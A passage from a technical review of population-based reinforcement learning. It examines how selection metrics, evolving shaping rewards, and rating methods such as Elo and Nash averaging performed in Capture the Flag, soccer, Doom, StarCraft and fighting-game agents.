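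Fetch measures something that the ranking did not. A population selected for winning matches could have become good only at tagging, and would then have done poorly on fetch, where there is nobody to tag. The full agent scored 84% as many flags as an agent of the same design trained only on fetch, which scored 44 per match. It also beat the single-memory agent trained only on fetch, which scored 30. Selection on winning, together with the rest of the training, therefore produced navigation skills that carried over to another task.

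It is harder to tell how many of the 37 flags came from cooperation. Jaderberg and colleagues say that the full agent learned to coordinate with its teammate while moving through the maze, and that the simpler versions did not. But two agents that ignored each other would still collect flags, and the results include no score for a single agent playing alone to compare against.

Training on generated maps may also help explain the agents' success on unfamiliar ones. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) tested this in a grid version of Capture the Flag in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 generated levels and tested them on 100 others. More training levels improved play on the test levels, usually with a small loss on the training levels. Each of these populations contained a single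 agent, so there was no ranking and no copying between agents. This suggests that varied maps can account for much of agents' success on new ones, whichever metric the outer loop uses. The size of the effect may differ in Quake, which is far more complex than a grid with a few rooms.

All the population versions in the Capture the Flag study ranked workers by the same Elo-based win probability, so the experiments do not show how much the choice of metric mattered. A direct test would have been easiest with fixed shaping, where all workers trained on Quake's points and their returns were on a common scale. The researchers could have ranked one such population by points and another by win probability. They had good reason to think winning was the better measure, since a player can collect points for tagging while its team loses.

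### Matches against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in the main test, in five tournaments of eight people. Each played two games against a mid-level scripted bot, then seven games in random teams. Their teammates and opponents in those seven games could be other people, full agents or single-memory agents. Players could not communicate, and nobody told them which players were agents. Because each person played so few games, Jaderberg and colleagues pooled the best 20% as "strong" players and the remaining 80% as "average".

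A pair of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of full agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then with a probability of 5%. Synced (2019) reported ratings from the published study of about 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong players and 1050 for average ones. Under the additive formula, an average player with one agent should beat two agents about 4% of the time, and a strong player about 15% of the time. The 5% falls within that range, but this is weak support for the formula because the researchers fitted the ratings to matches of the same kind.

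The researchers chose the strong group, only eight people, by their tournament results. Some of them probably had good luck in those games, so the group's rating may be a little too high, which would make the agents' lead look smaller than it was. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

The agents' advantage came partly from better aim and faster reactions. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people, and responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559. Selecting for wins favors whatever helps agents win, whether that is aim or teamwork. To estimate how much of the advantage came from aim, the researchers randomly cancelled some of the agents' tags. At 40% accuracy, below the human figure, the agents still beat a pair of mid-level bots 90% of the time, down from 100%. At human accuracy,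 though, they beat the bots by about as many flags as people did. The agents had not trained with this handicap, so the tests probably understate how well they could have learned to play with worse aim.

For the 2019 publication, DeepMind trained new agents that received each image after a 267-millisecond delay. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. Reaction time was therefore only part of the agents' advantage.

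#### Two professional testers

In a separate experiment, two professional games testers who could talk to each other played as a team against a fixed pair of agents. They began on a single complex map that had not appeared in training, and after six hours of practice they could win consistently. They played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps of those routes, and coordinated their captures to avoid them.

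The researchers then switched to a newly generated map for every game, as in training. The testers found no strategy that worked consistently, even after a total of 12 hours of practice. They won 25% of these games and drew 6.3%. Jaderberg and colleagues do not give the number of games, but both percentages fit four wins and one draw in 16 games. With a sample that small, the win rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

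The main text of the preprint gives only the 25% figure, and the defeat on the fixed map appears in its supplement. Ross notes that the *Science* paper also left out the defeat, which he found in a supplementary document for the press. Both results matter for judging the metric, because the agents achieved the 25% under the conditions in which the outer loop had selected them, while on the fixed map an opponent could study them.

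Training did not reward workers for varying their routes. The indoor map and the mix of workers changed from game to game. The other workers were also learning, but none could play the same frozen pair on the same map for hours and plan around its habits. A worker with predictable routes would therefore have lost few rating points for them, and other workers would have copied the habit along with the skills that made it win.

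## What happens when shaping rewards evolve under a separate selection metric?

When DeepMind selected simulated soccer players on match results alone, the players' training rewards shifted away from chasing the ball and towards goals. In theory, letting rewards change this way may help, because a learner with limited time, memory or foresight can do better at the real objective by training on a different reward. The experiments are weaker evidence for this benefit because they changed several other things along with the rewards.

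### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Shaping rewards can change which policy is best. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm about an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. If each metre towards the goal earns 1, a lap that goes 20 metres closer and 20 metres back earns 20, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

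Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known faults of this kind to shaping rewards that do not come from a potential. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the bicycle's lap earns 20 on the way out and loses 20 on the way back. With any discount, the shaping rewards over T steps add up to

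Σ γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In a long episode with γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero and leaves −Φ(s_0). That amount depends on where the agent started and not on what it did, so every policy's return shifts equally and the best policy stays the best. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potentials are also the only general way to add a reward safely. Any other addition can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

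The guarantee applies to one learner choosing among policies, but it does not make returns comparable across a population in which each worker has its own potential. If one worker's potential is −100 at the start and another's is 0, the first collects about 100 more in shaping reward for the same play. Ranking the two on training reward would favor the first, even though neither potential changes which policy is best.

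Potential-based shaping also has a limited effect on learning. Q-values are the agent's estimates of the return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with different Q-values. Good starting estimates can greatly speed up learning, but further experience gradually overwrites them.

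### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

If a learner will eventually find the best policy, potential-based shaping is enough, since the only thing left to improve is speed. Many learners never get that far. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore treat the reward as something to choose for its results. They separate the reward r, which the agent learns from, from a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole lifetime h. The optimal reward is the one that gives the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

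r* = argmax_r E[F(h)], where h is the lifetime of an agent that learns from r

The candidate rewards include the fitness itself, so the optimal reward achieves at least as much fitness on average as rewarding fitness directly. The experiments test whether it achieves more.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of times it eats. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after drinking it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best purely meal-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and performance fell sharply on either side of it. Rewards that made drinking too attractive kept the agent near the water, so it ate too seldom.

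The agent would in principle have learned to drink without the penalty, because drinking leads to meals. The penalty shortened that lesson, and 75,000 steps were too few for the slower one. In a second experiment, more time would not have helped. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent on a 3 × 3 grid where a worm appears at the end of one of three corridors. When the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent can see the worm only when standing on it, and it plans with a learned model that wrongly treats its current view as the full state of the world. The model therefore predicts food in places where the agent has eaten before. The researchers compared three rewards over lifetimes of 10,000 steps:

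| Reward | Mean worms eaten |
| --- | --- |
| 1 for eating, 0 otherwise | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best found: a small weight on eating, a large one on actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The agent that trained on the real goal did far worse than one that moved at random, because it got stuck where its model wrongly predicted food. Rewarding the agent for actions it had not taken recently made it search the corridors in turn. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed the problem, because it does not change which policy is best under the faulty model.

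Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, make the same separation, between the designer's goals and the agent's. In a version of the corridor world where the agent can see the worm, they varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the agent moved randomly under every reward, and with eight or more steps it could always plan its way to the food, so a different reward didn't help in either case. In between, the best reward sometimes helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. In the hidden-worm version, an agent with the best reward got 65% as much food as one that kept track of which corridors it had already checked. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward different from the designer's. If so, evolving rewards should matter less as learners improve, and a result from small networks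 may not carry over to larger ones.

Population-based training also separates the shaping reward from the selection metric, but it gives weaker evidence about any particular reward. Singh and colleagues started a new agent for each candidate reward and scored its whole lifetime. In a population, a worker's current score depends partly on weights that it, or the workers it copied, learned under earlier rewards. A reward can therefore spread because the worker using it already had a good network. Unlike a search for one fixed reward, though, population-based training can change the rewards during training.

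### The soccer study

Liu and colleagues' soccer experiments in the MuJoCo physics simulator show how much shaping rewards can change. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks the ball by spinning. Two teams of two play until the first goal or for 45 seconds, which is 900 steps at one action every 0.05 seconds. The experiments drew all four players at random from the 32 workers, whereas the Capture the Flag system favoured evenly matched games.

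Each worker had four reward channels:

- a reward for scoring
- a penalty for conceding
- the player's speed towards the ball, counted as zero when it moves away
- the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal

The first two rewards are rare and reflect the real aim, while the other two arrive at almost every step. The speed reward for chasing the ball has the same flaw as the bicycle reward, because a player can run at the ball, back off without penalty and run at it again for more reward. The reward for the ball's speed towards goal avoids this because the player loses reward when the ball rolls back.

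Every channel j had its own weight α_j and its own discount factor γ_j, so each worker trained to maximise

J = E[ Σ_j α_j Σ_t γ_j^t r_j(t) ]

With a single discount factor, a worker must look as far ahead for ball-chasing as it does for goals. Separate factors remove that constraint. For example, a worker could use γ = 0.9 for reaching the ball, so that a reward loses half its value after about a third of a second, and γ = 0.995 for goals, where this takes about seven seconds.

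#### How workers copied one another

A worker copied a randomly chosen rival if its Elo-predicted win rate against that rival was below 0.47. It could first copy after processing 2 billion frames, and then at most once every 400 million, which allows roughly 120 chances to copy in a run of 50 billion frames. The rival also had to have trained for 400 million frames since it last copied another worker.

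Ratings moved slowly because K was only 0.1. Against opponents of equal rating, a worker would need over 400 more losses than wins to fall the 21 points that correspond to the 0.47 threshold. A lucky run of matches therefore had little effect on the ranking, but a real improvement also took a long time to affect it.

The worker copied the donor's network, but for each hyperparameter it kept its own value or took the donor's with equal probability. Each hyperparameter then had a 10% chance of changing by 20%. If the four reward weights count as separate hyperparameters, the worker took all four of the donor's values only one time in 16. This mixing preserves variety, but the copied network often continued training under a different reward from before.

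#### How the rewards and the play changed

Early in training, the penalty for conceding evolved towards zero while the reward for scoring stayed important, but the penalty later rose again. Liu and colleagues interpret this as learning to score first and to defend afterwards. The Capture the Flag agents also came to weigh conceded captures more heavily late in training. The weight on chasing the ball fell quickly, and its discount factor settled at a value that favoured short-term returns. The discount factors for scoring, conceding and moving the ball towards goal rose, which lengthened the horizon for those rewards.

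The players' behaviour changed in a similar way. They first ran at the ball as fast as they could and crowded around it, then spread out and ran at it less. Passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, eventually as common as long-range interceptions, although the total number of passes stayed about the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested passing in a setup where one player has the ball, two opponents stand in front and a teammate stands on the left or right. In 100 episodes, an agent saved after 5 billion steps completed no passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other, while opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, the same agent completed 76 and 56 passes, and opponents made 24 and 27 interceptions.

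They also tested what influenced the players' choices by replacing parts of their input with plausible alternatives and measuring how much their action probabilities changed. The ball's position mattered most throughout training. From 5 billion steps on, the positions of other players mattered increasingly, and a teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's. No reward channel directly rewarded passing or good positioning, but both probably helped players win matches, so neither the inner nor the outer loop needed to reward them separately.

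#### What the ablations show

In an ablation, which removes or adds one component at a time to measure its effect, Liu and colleagues scored each version by its goal difference against three fixed teams. A match ends at the first goal, so a goal difference of 0.2 means a version won 20 percentage points more of its matches than it lost.

| Component added | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Copying and mutation | Performance rose quickly once copying began at 2 billion steps |
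| The two frequent shaping rewards | Agents soon beat a team that acted at random |
| Memory | Level with the three teams after 22 billion steps instead of 35 billion |
| Separate channels and discounts | Goal difference of 0.2 after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but a lower final level |

These tests show that shaping rewards helped, but they do not establish that evolving the reward weights helped. Every version with shaping rewards also used copying and mutation, and no version kept the weights fixed while the other settings evolved. The Capture the Flag comparisons have the same gap. The drift of the weights towards match results is consistent with selection on winning, but it could also have occurred because strong networks happened to have those weights.

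Liu and colleagues repeated training runs to separate the effects of selection from chance for settings other than the reward weights. In three runs of one version with different random seeds, the critic's learning rate and the entropy cost followed consistent paths. A setting that didn't affect performance would have drifted differently each time. Comparing the reward weights across runs in the same way would show whether selection or chance changed them.

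#### Three teams in a cycle

The three evaluators, teams A, B and C, came from a million-match tournament among ten teams that Liu and colleagues had trained in different ways for 25 billion frames each. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A.

The first figure includes any draws between A and B. B won the other 40.3% of their matches, so A won more often than B only if fewer than 19.4% were draws. The way Liu and colleagues selected the evaluators is stronger evidence for the cycle. They used Nash averaging, which looks for a mixture of teams that no choice of opponent can beat on average. If one of the three had beaten both others, it would have received all the weight given to the three in the mixture, but each received some.

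The weights depend on who beats whom and by how much. Suppose, as an illustration, that the percentages above were plain win rates, with no draws. Each team's weight is then proportional to the margin between the other two, because that is what makes each team break even against the mixture:

- A: 21.1 points, the margin of B over C, or 46% of the total
- B: 15.3 points, the margin of C over A, or 33%
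- C: 9.7 points, the margin of A over B, or 21%

Elo ranks the teams differently. B came first of the ten with a rating of 1084, C had 1069, and A came fifth with 1016. These ratings give B about a 60% chance of beating A (Liu and colleagues report 62%), although A had won or drawn most of their matches. If A and B had been workers in one population, A's expected win rate would have been 0.40, well below the 0.47 threshold for copying, so A would have copied a team that it usually beat or drew with.

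Liu and colleagues selected workers by Elo and used weighted goal difference only to evaluate them afterwards. The two measures gave different results for one of the main design choices. In a separate tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, the version with memory in both networks and separate channels had the highest Elo rating, but its results against the three evaluators were mixed. The researchers suggest that their training populations were less varied than the evaluators.

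### Doom populations and scripted opponents

*Sample Factory* used a similar arrangement for Doom agents that played one-against-one matches. The eight workers earned reward for kills, for damage to the opponent and for picking up new weapons, and lost reward for dying, for losing armour and for switching weapons too often. Every 5 million frames, the bottom 70% of the population could mutate. Each reward weight, along with the learning rate and other settings, had a 15% chance of rising or falling by a factor of 1.2. The selection metric was the win rate, which counted a match as 1 if the agent outscored its opponent and 0 if it drew or lost.

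The paper gives two versions of the copying rule. In the main text, a worker copied the best worker if its own win rate was less than half the best worker's. In the appendix, each worker in the bottom 30% copied a random worker from the top 30%, and in these matches only if their win rates differed by at least 0.35. Both rules use win rates, but the second leaves more variety because workers copy from several others.

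Another population of eight trained against the game's scripted bots. It soon won every match, so the win rate could no longer rank the agents, and the researchers selected on total kills instead. The final agents averaged 34.7 kills to the bots' 3.6. The population's best agent lost 78 of its 100 matches against the self-play agent, won 3 and drew 19.

Both populations in *Sample Factory* evolved their rewards under a separate selection metric, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of doing so. One population trained against learning opponents and was selected on wins, while the other trained against bots and was selected on kills. *Sample Factory* attributes the bot-trained population's defeat to overfitting to the bots, but selection on kills could also have contributed, by favouring agents that beat weak opponents by large margins over agents that were hard to beat. Training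 both populations against learning opponents, with one selected on wins and the other on kills, would show how much the metric mattered.

### Evolving the reward of a single agent

A separate selection metric can also be used in tasks without an opponent. In the robot-hand experiments of Petrenko and colleagues, reward coefficients evolved while the outer loop ranked workers on task success. Success is easy to define by the distance between object and target, but the best balance between reaching and lifting is hard to work out in advance.

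A search can also change the form of the reward function. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* looked for new reward functions using genetic programming, which keeps the better programs from a set of small ones and alters them. It reports that agents learned better with the rewards it found than with the task's own reward.

Searching over reward functions takes a lot of compute because testing each one requires training an agent on it. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in one small grid world, where a lifetime lasted only 10,000 or 20,000 steps. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward while the agent is learning, using gradients and knowledge of how the agent works. Population-based training also reduces the compute needed, by testing reward changes in workers that are training anyway. However, it gives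 each change only a short trial, so its greedy selection can eliminate a reward whose benefits appear late.

### Does a separate metric only move the design problem?

One objection is that the designer now has to choose a metric instead of a reward, and a wrong metric does as much harm as a wrong reward. Sorg and colleagues partly concede this, noting that separating the agent's goals from the designer's makes the design process more complex. The designer also still has to choose which events the shaping rewards cover. Liu and colleagues chose the four soccer channels, and the designers of Capture the Flag decided which events were good and which were bad. In both, the outer loop could adjust the weights but could not add a new kind of event.

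An outcome is usually easier to specify than a path to it. A soccer match already has a result, but few designers could have guessed that the penalty for conceding should fall almost to zero early in training and rise later, or that a thirst penalty of 0.04 would beat both smaller and larger ones. A selection metric also has a simpler job, since it only has to rank workers correctly, while a training reward has to guide their learning step by step, often before they have achieved anything that counts toward the real goal.

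The reply is persuasive when the outcome can be specified, as with a win or an object at its target, but weaker when the outcome is hard to specify. For example, a match result doesn't measure whether a player would work well with a stranger.

The optimal-reward argument makes a poor metric more dangerous because it holds for any fitness function. The search finds the reward that most increases the chosen metric, however poor that metric is. In another of Singh and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and fitness was the number of meals. Some of the reward functions they tested kept both boxes open more often than the best one did, but their agents did not stop to eat. A designer who used open boxes as the measure of successful foraging would have selected one of those rewards, and the agent would have learned not to eat.

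## What does a rating against the population measure, and where does it mislead?

An Elo rating measures how well a worker does, on average, against the players it currently meets. Two workers with the same rating can have different weaknesses, and a highly rated worker can have a weakness that nobody in the population exploits. In the soccer tournament, Elo ranked one team above another even though the lower-ranked team usually won or drew when the two met. The same kind of error can cause an outer loop to discard its most useful workers.

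### One number per player

Elo's formula turns a rating gap into odds, and the odds multiply along a chain of players. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C at the same odds, the ratings allow only one result for A against C, which is 9 to 1, or 90%. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), prove that ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities exactly only if every three players satisfy

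log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three terms are positive, so no ratings can fit.

A fitting procedure still returns ratings in that case. If all pairs play equally often, the fitted ratings correctly predict each player's total score but can be wrong about individual pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. Those three were Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network.

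| Result | Actual | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo gives each player two extra numbers, x and y, and adds x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j to the rating gap between players i and j before calculating the odds. With this term, the predictions can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

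An outer loop that compares two workers at a time could use the extended prediction directly, which would make a worker less likely to copy one it usually beats. But if the workers beat each other in a cycle, each would have another to copy, and the population could keep changing without improving.

### A population of ten

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates what selection on average results can do. Suppose that, of ten workers, two always play rock, two always play paper and six always play scissors. Each meets the other nine once, and a draw counts as half a win. A rock player beats the six scissors players, loses to the two paper players and draws with the other rock player, so it scores 6.5 out of 9, or 72%.

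| Population | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 rock, 2 paper, 6 scissors | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| 4 rock, 6 scissors | 83% | – | 28% |
| 10 rock | 50% | – | – |

The outer loop first copies rock over paper, the lowest-scoring type, and rock's score rises to 83%. It then copies rock over scissors. This leaves ten rock players with equal ratings, all of which would lose to a paper player.

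Elo ratings fitted to the first population would put rock about 158 points above scissors and 316 above paper. With a 316-point gap, the Elo formula gives rock an 86% chance of beating paper, a match rock always loses.

Paper scored badly only because the population contained so many scissors players, yet it was the only type that could beat the leader. The order of replacement also matters. If rock had replaced four of the scissors players first, leaving six rock, two paper and two scissors players, paper would have led with 72%.

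Real workers keep learning, so ten rock players that trained against one another would probably discover paper, and later scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a plain-language account of its StarCraft II agent, describes this cycle as an agent "chasing its tail", where it keeps beating its latest opponent without lasting progress.

### Why ratings can't show forgetting

Matches never change a population's average rating, so the population can get worse with no change in its ratings. Suppose 30 workers all lose the ability to defend against an early attack. Because none of them attacks early any more, their match results and ratings stay the same.

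*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) compares several ways of choosing training opponents for AlphaStar. Agents that trained only against the latest versions of themselves reached a high Elo rating against a set of test agents but were more forgetful, as measured by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

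Researchers usually anchor ratings by adding a player that never changes and holding its rating constant. Vinyals and colleagues fixed the rating of the game's built-in Elite bot at 0. If the whole population forgets a skill it needs against the bot, the population's ratings fall.

In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) used built-in computer-controlled players as references for agents trained on the fighting game Street Fighter II. These players were rated 1395 on the left side of the screen and 1541 on the right. They could beat most of the trained agents, which ratings among the trained agents alone would not have shown.

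A fixed player is useful for rating workers only while it can still win sometimes. A worker that beats it 99% of the time rates about 800 points above it, and one that beats it 99.9% of the time rates about 1,200 points above it. That 400-point gap comes from nine losses in a thousand games. The fixed player must also test the skill being measured. If the bot never attacks early, the population's rating against it doesn't measure how well the population defends against early attacks.

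### Copies of a beatable opponent

Balduzzi and colleagues show that duplicate agents distort averages even without a change in any agent's play. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 99% probability, which gives log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. They then add an exact copy of C.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against C's copy | Plain average | Nash average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
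| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 0 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C's copy | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only A, B and C, all three averages are zero. Adding the copy puts B on top because B now beats two opponents. Elo ratings fitted to the same win rates would place B about 180 points above A, which implies a 74% chance that B beats A, although A wins 99% of their matches.

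An agent's Elo rating depends on how many copies of each opponent are in the population, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can cause problems when Elo guides population-based training. The danger is greater than in an ordinary tournament because the *exploit* step makes copies by design. Each copy raises the ratings of workers that beat the donor and lowers the ratings of workers that lose to it. One round of copying can therefore change which worker ranks highest in the next.

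#### How Nash averaging works

Nash averaging, the remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, changes the weight that each opponent receives.

1. Put the log-odds for every pair of agents in a matrix.
2. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a mixture of agents, such as half A and half B. A player's payoff is the average log-odds of its mixture against the other's.
3. Find a mixture that no other mixture beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
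4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

For A, B and C alone, the mixture gives each agent one third. With the copy added, A and B keep a third each, and C and its copy get a sixth each. A's rating is 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, so the copy has no effect. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture contains only that agent, and the others' ratings measure how they do against it.

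If the winning move in the population of ten won 99% of the time instead of always, Nash averaging would rate rock, paper and scissors equally. The outer loop would then not favor rock over paper when copying agents, and all three moves would stay in the population.

#### Objections to Nash averaging

That example also shows a drawback, since the outer loop can't select on a metric that rates every agent equally. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that agents in the equilibrium mixture all receive the same rating. The method also depends on the size of scores, so one expected win of 10 counts for more than seven wins of 1. When games use different scoring scales, the choice of scale can change the result.

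Balduzzi and colleagues themselves show that small changes in the data can make the mixture jump. In another of their examples, A beats B, B beats C, and A and C are almost evenly matched. When A has a 49.5% chance of beating C (log-odds of −0.02), all three have a rating of 0. When that chance is 50.5% (log-odds of +0.02), the mixture puts all its weight on A, and B's rating falls to −1.51. This difference of one percentage point is smaller than the chance error over 1,000 matches, so in a training population B's rating could jump back and forth by luck.

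The method's ratings also depend entirely on which agents are included. If ten agents all play rock in rock-paper-scissors, it rates them equally, as Elo does, and the ratings don't show that paper would beat them. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend including a diverse set of agents, and caution that an adversarial choice of opponents may not suit every purpose.

### Rating methods since 2025

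Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated what happens when developers repeatedly improve models to raise their ratings. Each simulated model was a list of skill levels, and each prompt tested a particular mix of skills. At every step the researchers added a model built to receive the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the initial prompts happened to test most. Adding new prompts selected for how well they separated the models made this specialisation worse. Under ratings computed at an equilibrium, the models kept a broad range of skills over 32 trials.

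The simulated Elo rating is an average over prompts, so the fastest way to raise it is to improve on the most common kind of prompt. Workers in a population face the same pressure, with other workers in place of prompts. The simulation is simple and treats skills as independent, but it selects repeatedly on the rating, which makes it closer to an outer loop than the other work on rating methods covered here.

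Nash averaging is also limited to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps Nash averaging's resistance to copies in games with any number of players and any mix of shared and opposed interests. The method looks for a joint distribution over all players' strategies from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the expected change in payoff from switching to it, so it is never above zero.

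Many such distributions may exist. To select the most stable one, the method minimizes the largest possible gain from switching, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats the process for the remaining strategies. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings are unique and that adding copies of a strategy doesn't change them, but they do not test the method as a selection metric inside a training population.

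### Changing the opponents

A better formula can reweight only the matches that took place, so the other approach is to change whom workers play.

#### Past versions

An outer loop can save frozen copies of earlier workers and include them in the matches, so that a worker that has forgotten how to beat them loses games. The ranking then depends on how the results are combined. Suppose one worker beats 19 of 20 past versions 95% of the time but wins only 5% of its games against the other one, while a second worker beats all 20 of them 80% of the time. The first has the higher average win rate, 90.5% against 80%, despite its serious weakness against one version. Ranking by the lowest win rate puts the second worker ahead.

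*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of past game-playing programs written by a language model. A new program joins the pool once it wins at least 60% of its games against the programs already there. The method uses Elo ratings to choose the three programs that the next one starts from, and it picks higher-rated opponents more often. Lv and colleagues report that ratings rose steadily and that the programs beat those from simpler prompting methods. Because the entry rule uses an average win rate, a program could qualify by always beating six of ten opponents and always losing to the other four.

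#### A fixed panel

Workers can also play a panel of opponents chosen for the weaknesses they expose. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a league of strong opponents, frozen past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and others too cautious. The flawed players are included so that the agent also learns to win as much as possible from weak opponents, which it would get little practice at in a population of strong agents. The panel therefore partly defines what counts as skill, and its designers must know in advance which flaws matter. Any fixed panel also carries a risk of overfitting, as happened with Doom agents that trained only against scripted bots.

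#### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Vinyals and colleagues ran AlphaStar's league for 44 days and trained opponents specifically to find weaknesses. The league had 12 learning agents, and frozen copies of them added almost 900 players over time.

- Three main agents, one for each of StarCraft II's three races, learned to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters played against the main agents. Each joined the league as a frozen copy once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then restarted from a network trained on human games.
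- Six league exploiters played against all past players and looked for strategies that the whole league could not beat.

Main agents played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against past players. The remaining 15% were against main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters. Past opponents that were harder to beat were chosen more often. An opponent that the agent beats with probability x has weight (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays 71% of these games against the hardest opponent and about 1% against the easiest.

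Vinyals and colleagues chose this rule because an agent that maximises its average win rate may be easy to exploit. A rare but strong counter-strategy barely affects a uniform average, but under the weighted rule the agent keeps facing that strategy until it learns to beat it.

No agent in the league copies the weights of a higher-ranked one, so the league provides evidence about opponents, including where cycles arise, but does not directly test a selection metric. Counting only rock-paper-scissors cycles in which every win rate was at least 70%, the researchers found about 3 million that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of the difference is because nine of the 12 learning agents were exploiters. Still, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so one number would rank them reasonably well. Elo is less reliable when a population contains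 specialists.

The main agents also improved against separate opponents that followed 17 human-selected strategies, while the main exploiters became less successful. Both results suggest that the main agents became harder to exploit. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official server, where opponents did not know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues note that ratings earned under these conditions do not measure vulnerability to repeated play. Human testers used repeated play to beat the Capture the Flag agents on a fixed map.

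The method takes a lot of compute. Each of the 12 agents used 32 specialised processors for the full 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study with fewer resources, found that a single exploiter period would take more than 10 days if its exploiters trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's. It instead used a modified exploiter that continually added opponents of similar strength to the league.

### Highly rated agents that are easy to beat

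Exploitability measures how badly an agent loses to an opponent prepared specifically to beat it. Ding compared it with Elo ratings for five ways of training two-player Street Fighter II agents. He took the highest-rated agent from each method, froze it, and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. Each cell gives the result for the agent on the left side of the screen and then the right.

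| Training method | Best Elo rating | Success rate of the trained opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learners | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learners at different speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Uniform mixture of past versions | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Equilibrium mixture of past versions | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League of main agents and exploiters | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

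On the left side, the league agent's rating is about 600 points above those of the three weakest methods, which corresponds to an expected Elo win rate of 97% against them. But an opponent trained against it succeeded 94% of the time. Differences in exploitability between methods are mostly within the variation across three runs. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

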